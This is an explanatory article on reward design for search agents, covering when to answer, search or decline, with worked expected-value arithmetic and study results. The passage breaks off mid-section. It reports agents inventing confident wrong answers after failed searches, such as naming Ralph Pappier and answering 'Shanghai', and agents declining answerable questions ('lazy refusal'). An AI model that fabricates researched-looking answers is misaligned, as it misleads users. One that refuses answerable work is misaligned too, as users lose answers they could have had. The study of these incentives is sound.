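# Reward design for agents choosing among answering, searching and declining

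## The three choices, and what a right-or-wrong reward teaches

A *search agent* is a large language model that can query a retrieval tool. It can answer some questions using only what it learned in training, and such an answer is called a *memory answer*. It can also search before it answers, reading the results of each query and querying again if needed. Its third choice is *declining*, which means ending without an answer and stating that it does not know one or that the evidence does not support one.

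Developers mostly use reinforcement learning to teach search agents to choose among answering, searching and declining. The agent practises on questions with known answers, and a scoring rule grades each result. The rule can assign a score to a correct answer, a wrong answer, a decline and each search. The usual rule gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including declining. This *right-or-wrong reward* has produced agents that find far more answers than the models they started from, but it has also produced agents that hardly ever decline.

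### One question from start to finish

Consider the question of where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The answer on file is Italy. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, printed two complete attempts at it by two copies of one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. (An *attempt* is one run of the agent on one question, from reading it to answering or declining. Papers also say rollout or trajectory.)

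The first copy had trained for correctness alone. It planned to find the director and then the birthplace, and wrote a query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, a program runs the query, here against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The first passages were about other films and an Argentine director named Ralph Pappier. The agent wrote that none of them mentioned *Winds of the Pampas* and searched again. The second search returned Pappier's page, along with pages about a Chilean telenovela and a 1939 Western. The agent then wrote that, according to the results, Pappier had directed the film. It used its third and last permitted search to look up his birthplace and answered "Shanghai, China".

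The second copy had trained with a reward that also gives credit for some declines. It searched once, found three other films about the Pampas, and declined. For anyone who would act on the answer, declining is better than answering "Shanghai". But the question has an answer, and this agent had two searches left. The first copy's failed queries suggest that more searching would not have helped, though two queries are limited evidence.

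Agents in most of this research follow the same loop. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as alternating turns of reasoning and retrieval that continue until the agent has gathered enough to answer. Agents differ in when they stop and in what they do if they never gather enough.

### How scores change the agent

A language model picks each word partly by chance, so two attempts at the same question can differ considerably. Reinforcement learning uses these differences. The training program collects attempts, scores them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words and searches in better-scored attempts more likely and those in worse-scored attempts less likely. Over thousands of questions, these adjustments produce a policy, which is a settled tendency to search in some situations and answer in others. In the simplest version,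 the agent receives only a score at the end of each attempt, with no examples of when to search.

Most of the work on search agents uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It draws several attempts at the same question, often five or eight, and compares them with each other. An attempt that beats the group's average becomes more likely, and one that falls below it becomes less likely. The size of the push is the attempt's *advantage*:

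advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times under the right-or-wrong reward, answering correctly twice, answering wrongly four times and declining twice. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other six gets about −0.58, so a decline is discouraged exactly as much as a wrong answer. If none of the eight had been correct, every score would equal the average and the agent would learn nothing from the group. No mix of eight attempts gives a decline a positive advantage.

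Standard GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a sensible search inside a failed attempt becomes less likely. Wu and colleagues estimated how often this happens by counting a penalised search step as probably sound if every document it retrieved also appeared in correct attempts at the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of the penalised steps met this criterion.

### Why a guess beats declining

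Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best answer is correct. Under the right-or-wrong reward, giving that answer earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average, while declining earns 0. Answering therefore earns more on average whenever *p* is above zero, which it nearly always is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the general form of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider any grader that gives each response 0 or 1 and gives every "I don't know" a 0. They show that declining is never among the test-taker's best responses, whatever it believes about which answers are correct. They compare the test-taker to a student in an exam that awards a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, who should answer every question. Under such a grader, a model that guesses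 whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues were writing mainly about benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong. The same arithmetic applies to training, because a right-or-wrong reward grades answers the same way while the model is still learning. Guessing is the best policy under that reward, but a given training run may not produce a model that guesses, so measurements are needed to check whether it does.

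Searching does not change the comparison between answering and declining. Before the first query, *p* is the chance that an answer from memory is correct. Good passages raise *p*, perhaps close to 1, but even with useless passages the agent keeps whatever chance it has of guessing correctly, which is still better than zero, as Kalai and colleagues point out for models with retrieval. Since the reward does not penalise searching, another search is worth making as long as it might raise *p*, up to whatever limit the developers impose.

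Some developers replace the strict 0 or 1 with an overlap score called F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares some of its text with the correct one. This doesn't increase the reward for declining, and if anything it makes guessing slightly more attractive, because a near miss now earns some credit.

### Search-R1 and the question sets

The usual baseline for an agent that learns from correctness alone is Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Its reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference text exactly and 0 otherwise. The instructions explain how to search and how to answer, but offer no way to decline. Jin and colleagues trained mainly with PPO, an older algorithm that compares attempts with a second, learned model's predictions. They also tested GRPO, which uses a group average instead. They applied the training updates only to text the model wrote, not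 to the retrieved passages. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, leaving out those passages raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1%.

The method is good at producing correct answers, which is what it rewards. Its average of 43.1% over seven question sets compares with 30.4% for a system that always retrieves once and then answers, and 27.6% for the same base model after similar training without a search tool. The number of searches and the reward both rose during training, so evidently much of the extra searching helped.

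Four of those question sets recur throughout the literature on declining:

- Natural Questions consists of single-hop questions, for which one retrieved fact can be enough.
- HotpotQA is a multi-hop set, built so that the agent has to combine facts from more than one place.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA is another multi-hop set, whose makers designed it to test the separate steps of the reasoning.
- MuSiQue chains single-hop questions together into multi-hop ones, and it is the hardest of the four.

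Jin and colleagues trained a 7B agent on Natural Questions and HotpotQA together. Its answers matched the reference answers for 48.0% of questions in Natural Questions, 43.3% in HotpotQA, 38.2% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19.6% in MuSiQue.

### Four ways to go wrong

A reward for search agents has to prevent four failures, and the right-or-wrong reward deals properly with only one of them.

The most obvious mistake is *guessing without searching*. Jin and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model with no search tool wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The perfume is Britney Spears's, and the answer is McComb, Mississippi. That model's only alternative was to decline, but an agent with a search tool can make the same mistake by not using it. The right-or-wrong reward discourages this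 to the extent that searching improves the agent's chance of being right, so the effect is weak when the search tool is poor or the agent uses it badly.

*Over-searching* is searching when it cannot improve the outcome, because the agent already knows the answer or because no search will find it. Search-R1's agent did this while answering the perfume question correctly. Its first query identified Spears, and its second returned a passage naming McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for the location of "McComb, Mississippi". Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as the agent verifying its own conclusion. That is a fair description of some extra searches, but this query already contained the fact the agent was looking for. The agent still received the full reward of 1.

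*Premature declining* is giving up on a question that a search would have answered. Jin and colleagues' agent needed only one query to identify Ronald Ryan as the man whose death helped to end capital punishment in Australia and later became the subject of a stage play. An agent that declined on first reading the question would have missed that answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call this behaviour "lazy refusal" and attribute it to the fact that writing a refusal takes much less effort than carrying out a search of several steps. Liu and colleagues' figures give an idea of how common it can be in an agent rewarded for declining. A comparison agent trained only for correctness failed 76.7% of the questions that their 7B agent declined, even with five tries. It got the rest right at least once, though some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.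 The right-or-wrong reward does prevent premature declining, since a decline earns nothing and a successful search earns 1.

The last failure is *inventing an answer after a failed search*, as the first agent did with Ralph Pappier. Search-R1's agent did much the same when asked which award the expanded version of a 2008 magazine article had been a finalist for. Its searches kept returning a page about the article that didn't mention an award, and it answered "National Magazine Award". The correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize. A wrong invention like this scores 0, the same as an honest decline, and an invented answer is occasionally correct. This failure is probably the most damaging of the four to a user, because the long record of searches before it makes the answer look researched.

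### What training did to declining

Liu and colleagues measured the effect directly by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any search training with a version of the same model trained by the method of *ReSearch* (2025), which applies GRPO without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The training reward combined F1 with a check that the output had the right format, and it gave no reward for declining.

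The test had 80 questions, 20 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a small hand-written set of two-step questions. Both models received an added instruction to output "I DON'T KNOW" if they could not solve the question, and GPT-4 judged the answers. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions answered correctly, *precision* is the share of answers that were correct, and the *decline rate* is the share of all questions declined. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

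| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 41 |
| Wrong | 32 | 36 |
| Declined | 15 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 41.25% | 51.25% |
| Precision | 50.76% | 53.24% |
| Decline rate | 18.75% | 3.65% |

(Three questions in 80 would be 3.75%, so the printed 3.65% is probably a slip.)

The trained agent answered 12 more questions than the original model, with eight more correct answers and four more wrong ones. A better searcher should decline less often because it can find more of the answers. But the trained agent declined only three questions and was still wrong on 36. Its declines had fallen sharply even though its errors had risen.

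Eighty questions is a small sample. By a rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent, the drop in declining is about three standard errors, or three times the size of ordinary chance variation, so it is unlikely to be luck. The rise in accuracy is little more than one standard error. The rise in precision is about a third of one, so this test alone doesn't show that precision improved.

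In larger tests, agents trained with a right-or-wrong reward also declined few questions or none. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B agent with GRPO and a correctness reward, keeping the other settings the same as for their declining agent, and tested it on 725 questions from the same four sources. Its accuracy and precision were identical on every set, which can happen only if an agent declines nothing. Zhang and colleagues separately trained two agents on the same base model with a decline reward of zero and averaged their results over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The first, which went straight into reinforcement learning, declined 1.7% of the questions and got half of its answers wrong. The second, which had a *warm start* of supervised training on example attempts, declined 1.2% and got 44% of its answers wrong.

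## Setting the error penalty, the decline reward and the search cost

A right-or-wrong reward favors guessing because a wrong answer loses nothing and declining earns nothing. A designer can change both values and can also penalize searching. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *w* (the *error penalty*), declining earns *a* (the *decline reward*), and each search loses *c* (the *search cost*). The right-or-wrong reward is the case in which *w*, *a* and *c* are all 0.

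Any choice of error penalty, decline reward and search cost implies a best policy, and a short calculation can find it. The calculation is worth doing before training, because some reasonable-looking values give the agent more reward for declining questions that a search would answer, or for guessing without searching.

### The answer threshold

Suppose the agent has finished searching and its best answer has a chance *p* of being correct. Answering then earns 1 with chance *p* and loses *w* otherwise:

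value of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* = *p*(1 + *w*) − *w*

Declining earns *a* for certain. Answering is better when *p*(1 + *w*) − *w* is more than *a*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*w* + *a*) / (1 + *w*)

The right-hand side is the *answer threshold*. Some examples:

| Error penalty *w* | Decline reward *a* | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
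| 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% |

The decline reward must lie between −*w* and 1 to be useful. If it is 1, declining is at least as good as answering, even when the agent is certain. If it is −*w*, declining is as bad as being wrong, so the agent should always answer.

The threshold depends on both *w* and *a*. An exercise in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between acting and holding back when an event has a 30% chance of happening. The penalty is 20 for a false alarm and 80 for a miss. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so it is better to act, even though the event probably won't happen. If either penalty is missing, the correct response is that there isn't enough information to decide. A designer who chooses *w* carefully but leaves *a* at a convenient default has much the same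 problem.

The threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a classifier should reject an input instead of classifying it. In Dalitz's *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, the rule is to reject an input when every class has a probability below 1 − *t*, where *t* is a chosen number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* puts the same rule in terms of losses, with the classifier abstaining when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from rejecting. Under the rewards used here, a wrong answer is worse than a correct one by 1 + *w* and a decline is worse by 1 − *a*, so Chow's *t* is (1 − *a*)/(1 + *w*) and the answer threshold is 1 − *t*.

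Chow also found that the error rate can be worked out from the rejection rate alone, because the threshold determines how likely borderline answers are to be wrong. At a threshold of 90%, answers that only just qualify have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the designer raises the threshold slightly, so that the agent declines 100 more questions, the agent avoids about 10 wrong answers but loses about 90 correct ones. At a threshold of 50%, 100 more declines would remove about 50 of each. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many correct answers to give up for each error avoided.

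Dalitz points out that Chow assumed the probabilities were known. If the program's estimates of them are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off.

### What a search is worth

An agent that hasn't searched yet has to compare answering and declining with the value of looking first. Let *s* be the chance that a search finds usable evidence. If it does, the agent's best answer is right with chance *h*. If it doesn't, the best answer is right with a lower chance, *l*. Either way the agent then takes the better of answering and declining, so

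value of searching = −*c* + *s* × max(*a*, *h*(1 + *w*) − *w*) + (1 − *s*) × max(*a*, *l*(1 + *w*) − *w*)

The chance that the memory answer is right is usually lower after a failed search (*l*) than before it (*p*), because a search would often have found support for a right answer.

An agent faces three questions with *w* = 1, *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.1. It already knows the answer to the first, could probably find the answer to the second by searching, and would almost never find the answer to the third that way.

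| | Known | Findable | Unfindable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right from memory (*p*) | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a search succeeds (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance of being right after success (*h*) | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of being right after failure (*l*) | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Value of answering now | **0.90** | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Value of declining now | 0 | 0 | **0** |
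| Value of searching | 0.79 | **0.38** | −0.06 |

For the findable question, answering with good evidence earns an expected 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. After a failed search, answering would earn an expected 0.15 × 2 − 1 = −0.7, so the agent declines and gets 0. Searching therefore has an expected reward of −0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.38. The best policy is to search, then answer if the search succeeds and decline if it fails.

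The same calculation for the unfindable question gives −0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = −0.06, so declining at once is better and, in this case, not premature.

For the known question, the agent will answer regardless of what the search returns, so searching lowers its reward by 0.1 with no benefit. An example in the economics paper *Pandoras box* has the same structure. A student can pay 0.25 to inspect a school that may be worth 1, 2 or 5. If the student's alternative is worth less than 1, the student will enrol regardless of what the inspection reveals, and the fee is wasted. Information has value only if some possible result would change the decision or improve the answer.

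Now set *w*, *a* and *c* to 0, which restores the right-or-wrong reward. The agent still answers the known question from memory, though only just (0.95 against 0.945 for searching). It still searches on the findable question, which is worth 0.60 against 0.30 for an immediate guess. But after a failed search a guess earns 0.15 on average and declining earns 0, so the agent guesses. On the unfindable question, searching is worth 0.102 and an immediate guess 0.10. The agent therefore searches, almost always finds nothing, and gives an answer with a 6% chance of being right. For every 100 questions of each kind, the two reward schemes lead to these results:

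| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findable, right-or-wrong reward | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Findable, *w* = 1, *a* = 0, *c* = 0.1 | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Unfindable, right-or-wrong reward | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Unfindable, *w* = 1, *a* = 0, *c* = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With the new reward values, the agent loses 6 correct answers on the findable questions and avoids 34 wrong ones. It had made up those 34 answers after a failed search, such as the claim that Ralph Pappier directed *Winds of the Pampas*.

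### When to stop searching

An agent whose first search has failed can try again. Suppose that on the findable question a second search has a 0.2 chance of succeeding and a third has a 0.1 chance, and that good evidence still makes the answer 90% likely to be right. The second search is worth −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.06, so the agent should try it. If that also fails, the agent should decline, because a third search is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.02.

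In general, an agent should search again while the expected gain exceeds the search cost *c*. When the alternative is declining, the expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the difference in reward between a well-supported answer and a decline. That difference is 0.8 here, so another search is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for how the chance of success falls. Their agents are missing a piece of information and can either search old records for it or ask a busy human. Let *r* be the chance that the records contain the information, and *f* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with chance

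*r* *f* (1 − *f*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *f*)^*k*)

Each failure makes it more likely that the information isn't there. In one example, *r* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.5, so the chance of success starts at 30% and falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. With a cut-off of 12.5%, an agent should give up after the third failure.

The cut-off also depends on the reward for the alternative. In the same example, Wang and colleagues vary the penalty for interrupting the human. The agent should ask at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. Lowering the decline reward likewise gives an agent reason to search for longer.

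The search costs an agent has already incurred shouldn't affect whether it answers. Suppose an agent has made two searches at 0.1 each and has an answer with a 40% chance of being right. With *w* = 1 and *a* = 0, answering brings its total to −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 and declining leaves it at −0.2. Both totals include the 0.2 for the searches, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the search cost. The answer threshold is therefore the same after five searches as after none. Once the search has failed, only the error penalty and the decline reward can discourage a guess.

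This result holds when the designer subtracts the search cost from the reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount for each retrieval. Its reward for question answering has no error penalty or option to decline, but combining such a discount with an error penalty would move the threshold. If *w* = 1 and a search halves the reward for a correct answer, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 67%, up from 50%.

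*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) is the standard treatment of search with a fee. Pandora faces several closed boxes and pays a fee to open each one. She can stop at any time and take either the best prize she has found or a fallback reward she had from the start. A box's *reservation price* is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, then the next highest, and stop when the best reward available to her exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box. If a box has an opening fee *c* and contains a prize *R* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, its reservation price is *R* − *c*/*p*.

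An option with a higher average payoff can have a lower reservation price. Weitzman describes a research department that can develop either of two technologies, or both in turn. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes longer, and has a 0.2 chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is worth far more alone, but starting with omega is slightly better (56.3 against 55.9 after discounting) because a success with omega would end the search.

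If every box might contain the same prize, the rule is even simpler. Pandora should first open the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. An agent with two search tools should try one that costs 0.02 and works 30% of the time before one that costs 0.1 and works 60% of the time. Weitzman assumed that the boxes' contents are independent. The results of two queries to the same search engine rarely are, so after a failure the agent should lower its estimate of the next query's chance of success, as in Wang and colleagues' formula.

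All the calculations so far compare stopping now with making exactly one more search. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this comparison a one-stage look-ahead rule. In *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, Chow and Robbins (1961) proved that, under some technical conditions, it gives the best policy in what they called the monotone case, where once another step isn't worth taking, no later step will be either. (This is Y. S. Chow, not the C. K. Chow of the reject rule.) Repeated searches for a single fact, with a falling chance of success, fit the monotone case.

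In multi-hop questions, the first search often doesn't help on its own. To find where the singer behind a perfume was born, an agent must first identify the singer, and that query may reveal nothing about the birthplace. Suppose it succeeds with chance 0.8, after which a second query finds the birthplace with chance 0.7. At *w* = 1, *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.1, an agent looking one step ahead sees a search cost of 0.1 and no gain, so it declines. An agent looking two steps ahead values the plan at −0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27. For questions like this, the designer has to value the whole chain of searches.

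### How the prices interact

Each price has an obvious purpose, but its effect depends on the other two.

*A search cost without an error penalty favours guessing.* If the search cost for the findable question rises to 0.35, with *w* = 0 and *a* = 0, searching is worth 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 and an immediate guess is worth 0.30. The agent therefore guesses from memory and is wrong 70% of the time. With *w* = 1, the guess is worth −0.40 and searching is worth 0.48 − 0.35 = 0.13, so the agent searches. If the search cost rose above 0.48, the agent would decline. The search cost makes searching less attractive, but the error penalty and the decline reward determine whether the agent guesses or declines instead.

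*A generous decline reward favours premature declining.* Keep *w* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 and raise *a* to 0.7. Declining the findable question at once earns 0.70. Searching earns −0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.66, so the agent declines a question that it would probably have answered correctly. The limit is 0.8 − 0.1/0.6, or about 0.63, which is Weitzman's reservation price with declining as Pandora's fallback. Checking the answer threshold alone wouldn't reveal the problem. The threshold at these prices is 85%, and good evidence makes the answer 90% likely to be right. (A fixed decline reward can also make training collapse into declining everything, which is a separate danger.)

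*Rewards that set the same threshold can lead to different amounts of searching.* A designer who wants a threshold of 90% could choose *w* = 9 and *a* = 0, or *w* = 1 and *a* = 0.8. Suppose the search cost is 0.1, and a search succeeds 60% of the time, which makes the answer 98% likely to be right. If the search fails, the agent declines. With the first pair of values, searching is worth 0.38 and declining 0, so the agent searches. With the second, searching is worth 0.796 and declining 0.8, so the agent declines without searching.

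The algebra explains the difference. Answering beats declining by (1 + *w*) × (*p* − threshold), so a larger error penalty widens the gap between good and bad outcomes, and a fixed search cost becomes small beside it. If the agent would decline both now and after a failed search, searching is worthwhile when

*s* × (*h* − threshold) > *c* / (1 + *w*)

The best policy depends on the error penalty, the decline reward and the search cost only through the threshold and the ratio *c*/(1 + *w*), so those are the two numbers to check when judging someone else's reward.

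*A severe error penalty can make a search pointless.* With *w* = 9, *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.1, good evidence on the findable question makes the answer 90% likely to be right, which is exactly the agent's threshold for answering. Answering then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, the same as declining, so the agent loses the 0.1 search cost and gains nothing. Searching would be worthwhile only if good evidence made the answer more than about 91.7% likely to be right.

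That conclusion assumes a single search. Suppose the agent can follow a successful search with a second one for independent confirmation. The second search finds confirmation 80% of the time, which raises the chance of being right to 98%. Otherwise the chance drops to 58% and the agent declines. The second search is worth −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.54, and the whole plan is worth −0.1 + 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.22. The strict penalty therefore leads the agent to search more when it can check its evidence, rather than decline as it would with only one search.

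*Rescaled rewards need a rescaled search cost.* Some designers reward correct, wrong and declined attempts with 1, −1 and 0, and others use 1, 0 and 0.5. The second set is the first with 1 added to each number and the result halved, so both give a threshold of 50%. The two sets are equivalent only if the designer also halves the search cost *c*. For example, the second search on the findable question has a 0.2 chance of success. Under 1, −1 and 0, its expected gain is 0.16, which justifies a cost of 0.1. Under 1, 0 and 0.5, the gain is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08, so the search is worthwhile at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.1.

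If the designer halves the cost, the two schemes are equivalent under GRPO, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages.

### Deriving the prices from a use

The error penalty, decline reward and search cost should be based on what happens to the person who asked. Setting them requires four estimates in a common unit, each measured against not having asked: the value of a correct answer, the harm done by a wrong one, the loss to the user from a decline, and the money and time a search takes. Dividing the last three by the value of a correct answer gives *w*, *a* and *c*.

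By this measure, the decline reward is usually negative, because a user who gets no answer loses time and may have to look elsewhere. It is positive only if the decline is useful in itself, for instance because it stops someone from relying on a rumour. A designer who prefers positive numbers can rescale all the rewards together.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the method for a trivia service and for an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Each column is scaled so that a correct answer is worth 10.

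| | Trivia service | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +10 | +10 |
| Wrong answer | −5 | −190 |
| Decline | −2 | −4 |
| Each search | −1 | −0.2 |
| Error penalty *w* | 0.5 | 19 |
| Decline reward *a* | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Search cost *c* | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Answer threshold | 20% | 93% |

A correct medical answer is worth more to the user, so the same few seconds and fraction of a cent spent on a search are a smaller share of its value.

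With these values, the trivia agent should search on the findable question. If its search tool is down, it should answer from memory, with a 30% chance of being right, because a wrong guess does little harm and declining is annoying. The medical agent should decline the findable question if a successful search would make its answer only 90% likely to be right. If a reference work would raise that to 99%, with the same 60% chance of success, searching is worth 0.30 and declining −0.4. Improving the source may therefore help a medical assistant more than adjusting the reward.

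The best choice on the known question also differs between the two services. If a successful search would raise the agent's chance of being right from 95% to 99%, then for the trivia service, answering from memory is worth 0.93 and searching 0.87, so searching would be over-searching. For the medical assistant, answering from memory is worth 0 and searching 0.66, so it should search. With a source that good, the medical agent should also keep looking for longer, until the next search has less than about a 2% chance of success, whereas the trivia agent, with its 90% evidence, should stop at about 10%.

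The same error penalty, decline reward and search cost may not suit every question an assistant receives. A medical assistant may have to say how late a pharmacy stays open as well as whether two drugs are safe together. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, similarly object to fixed confidence thresholds for agents that can ask their users questions, because such thresholds need tuning for each task and don't reflect how much is at stake. Their method weighs the expected gain from asking against the effort it demands of the user, in settings from casual games to medical diagnosis. A designer can apply the same idea in training by giving the more dangerous types of question a larger *w*.

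The harm from a decline is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, because it can extend beyond the question declined. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on personal finance decisions. Some participants had an AI adviser that always gave advice, and others had one that sometimes withheld it. The researchers chose the withheld cases at random and kept the quality of the advice equal, so any difference came from how people reacted. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make other people less likely to accept it. The harm from declining may therefore differ between a tool for pharmacists and one for patients, even if both receive the same questions.

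Similar arithmetic applies when an agent retrieves its own past experience. Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, considers coding agents that store earlier repairs and have to decide whether to reuse one. A locked database and an outdated database migration can produce almost identical error logs but need different repairs, so a similar-looking memory may be harmful. Iscan's reward gives 2 for a verified reuse, 1 for an accepted one and 0.5 for correctly leaving a memory out. It subtracts 4 for using a wrong memory and 1 for a rejected one. Leaving the memory out is better when

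4 × P(wrong) + 1 × P(rejected) + 0.5 × P(rightly left out) > 2 × P(verified) + 1 × P(accepted)

Suppose the memory is either right, in which case using it earns the verified reward, or wrong, in which case the agent should leave it out. The agent should then use the memory only if it has more than about a 69% chance of being right. Unlike a fixed decline reward, Iscan's reward of 0.5 is earned only when leaving the memory out was correct.

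Iscan presents this boundary as simple algebra, not as a theorem about whole debugging sessions, and the tests were small and ran offline. At its conservative setting, the controller used no memory in a benchmark of 56 cases, and 42.9% of the cases were wrongful abstentions. Iscan also reports that changing the size of the rewards did not always change what the controller chose, so a designer should check that a change to the rewards has altered the agent's behaviour.

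### Whether an agent can follow the rule

An agent can't infer from the reward values alone how likely it is to know a particular answer or to find it, so it has to estimate those chances. Ding and colleagues' experiments suggest that a language model finds this harder than calculating the best action from them. They gave Qwen3-8B a small version of Pandora's problem with three boxes and one prize, which was discounted for each box it checked. The model followed the best policy in 23% of 100 cases without the probabilities and in 94% with them. With its reasoning switched off, it managed only 20% even when it had the probabilities.

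They then tested the same model on 1,000 questions about obscure facts from the PopQA dataset, letting it retrieve once before answering. The best rule is to retrieve when the chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by the discount, is at least the chance of being right from memory. The model's stated confidence was a very poor estimate of its chance of being right from memory. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.618. A correction fitted on separate questions reduced it to 0.029.

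Giving the model its corrected confidence raised the average discounted reward from 0.283 to 0.293, a much smaller gain than in the three-box problem. Never retrieving earned 0.226 and always retrieving earned 0.213, so the model achieved most of its improvement over these fixed strategies without any estimates.

Training with the correct discounts didn't remove the difficulty in a third task, where the model had to read data files in unknown formats. It could test a file's format first, which reduced the reward, or go straight to running code. Reinforcement learning with the discounted reward produced an agent that always tested first, whatever the relative discounts for testing and running code. When Ding and colleagues supplied estimated format probabilities during training, the agent varied its choice with the discounts, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

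## Charging for searches during training

An agent trained under the right-or-wrong reward has no incentive to skip a search. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked one such agent during training and found that by step 50 it almost never answered without searching. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the published 7B Search-R1 agent on seven question sets. The agent searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory.

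The obvious remedy is to charge for searching, and designers have tried three forms of charge:

- A *fixed charge* takes the same amount off the reward for each search, like the search cost *c*.
- A *discount* multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a number that shrinks as the searches add up.
- A *selective charge* applies only to searches that the question didn't need, so the designer has to estimate how many it did need.

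The calculations with *c* penalized every search, whatever the outcome. Most of the methods below penalize searches only when the answer is correct, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether it follows five searches or none.

### Fixed charges

Lin and colleagues object to penalizing each search because an agent can reduce the penalty by searching less, without getting better at judging when to search. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, minus 0.05 for each search used to reach the correct answer. Its average accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 38.1% for an agent trained without the penalty.

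The charge did teach the agent to use its memory. Of the questions it could have answered that way, it answered 76.8% without searching. But it also answered many others without searching, and only 36.1% of its memory answers were correct. (The test required an exact match with the reference text, so it probably marked some good answers wrong.)

The charge is too small to explain this result, since a correct answer after one search still earns 0.95, and the agent should therefore skip the search only if its memory is at least 95% as reliable as searching. A more likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four attempts at an easy question are all correct and use zero, one, one and two searches, their scores are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A charge of 0.005 per search would give the same advantages. If the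 attempt with two searches had been wrong, the advantages would have been +0.66, +0.54, +0.54 and −1.73, and the charge would have had little effect.

On questions that the agent always gets right, then, even a tiny charge discourages searching about as strongly as training discourages wrong answers on other questions. The agent may then also search less on questions where it needs to search. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits Tang and colleagues' own trial of a fixed charge, in which the number of searches fell sharply, accuracy stayed below that of an agent with no charge, and training collapsed at around step 250.

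*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may discourage an agent from trying its tools at all. An agent that hasn't yet learned to write a good query gains little from searching, so the easiest way for it to improve its score is to stop searching.

### Discounts that compare attempts

A discount can account for the difficulty of the question. *OTC* (Optimal Tool Calls; Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposed one that compares each attempt with the others at the same question. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) adopted this discount, added two harsher ones, and examined whether the resulting agents search only when they cannot answer from memory.

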